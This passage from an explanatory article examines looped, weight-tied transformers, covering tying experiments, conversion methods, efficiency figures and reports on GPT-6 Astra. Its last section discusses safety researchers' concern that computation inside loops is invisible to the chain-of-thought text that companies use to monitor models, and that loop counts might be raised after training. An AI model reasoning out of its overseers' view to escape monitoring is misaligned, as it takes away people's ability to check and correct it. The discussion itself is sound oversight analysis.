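At all four sizes, the untied twin reached a lower average loss than its tied counterpart. It could have matched the tied model exactly by keeping both copies of the block equal, so the copies must have learned useful differences. This is evidence against the view that separate layers learn nearly the same weights anyway and that tying them therefore barely raises the loss.

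Layers can also become different without lowering the loss much. In his 32-layer mixture of experts, Jaggi measured how often pairs of tied layers gave the same token to the same first-choice expert. They agreed 79% of the time with everything tied and 16% of the time when each layer had its own router, but the separate routers reduced the loss by only 0.005. Separate attention weights made a much larger difference to the loss, as described earlier. The layers evidently need to gather different information from the text, while their choice of experts matters less.

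Leaving the first and last layers out of the loop also helps. In Jaggi's model, tying the whole stack raised the loss by 0.218, whereas tying all but two layers at each end raised it by 0.121. This is consistent with several studies cited in *SMELT*, which found that middle layers are the best ones to loop.

Similar internal states don't establish that layers are redundant. One reason is that each transformer block adds its output to the state it receives. If the output is small, the states before and after the block will be alike, whatever the block's weights are.

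Converting a trained model into a looped one is a stronger test. Bae and colleagues did this with the low-rank corrections described earlier. According to Jaggi, the converted models recovered most, though not all, of the original model's performance. This shows that a nearly tied network can do much of what the original did. Because the conversion involved further training, it doesn't show that the original blocks were near-copies.

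Later methods make different compromises. Mixture-of-Recursions uses a small router to set how many passes each token gets, and RingFormer uses low-rank matrices to give the shared block a different signal at each depth. In contrast, SOLAR makes a trained model deeper by duplicating some of its middle layers, then continues training without keeping the copies' weights identical.

### Looped models in use

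Engineers use loops partly because a looped model needs less memory for a given depth, which matters on small devices and makes it easier to fit a large model on a chip. Some looped models can also run extra passes on hard inputs.

Jaggi reports that Ouro models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times. If nearly all the weights are in that stack, the two models do as much arithmetic per token as ordinary models with about 5.6 billion and 10.4 billion weights. They need about a third of the storage of the models they match but, on that assumption, use 30% to 40% more compute per token.

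Other looped models use very different numbers of passes. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a 2026 essay, lists an average of 32 passes in training for Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights, four for Ouro, and two for Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion weights. This drop is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' finding that two loops are the most efficient looped setting, though the models differ in many other ways.

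Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model with about 3 billion parameters, runs a stack of 22 layers twice, which nearly doubles the compute without increasing the storage. According to Sebastian Raschka's summary of the developers' report, two passes retained about 75% of a standard architecture's token efficiency, while more passes gave barely any further improvement and required much more compute for training.

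### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which was about to be released. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, writes that the reason was efficiency, since the method can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt.

Looping reduces the number of weights that a chip has to store and fetch, but not the amount of arithmetic in a network of a given width and depth. A commenter on the essay about Astra interpreted the Loopie results as a speed-up of about 30% from better use of memory bandwidth. A looped model could save compute if it needed to write fewer intermediate steps before answering.

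Several safety researchers objected to the reported design because calculations inside a loop don't appear in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Companies monitor AI systems partly by reading that text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers also said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning readable.

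Pachocki's statement implies a limit on how much computation Astra can do before producing each token, but not how many loops it uses, because a stack of 32 layers used twice has the same depth as 64 separate layers. The essay's author guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. Latent Space, a publication whose writers had early access to the model, calls it "lightly looped".

Raschka considers looping a minor change to the architecture and points out that ordinary layers also do calculations that nobody can read as text. The essay's author agrees that a looped model is no harder to monitor than an untied one of the same depth, but is more worried that a company might be able to increase the number of loops after training, whereas an ordinary model has a fixed number of layers. The essay quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a loop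 count that is low now but easy to raise.

Astra's performance provides very little evidence about weight tying. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test based on logic puzzles, compared with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research across pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Because so much changed at once, measuring how much of the improvement came from reusing weights would require an untied version of Astra trained on the same data with the same compute.
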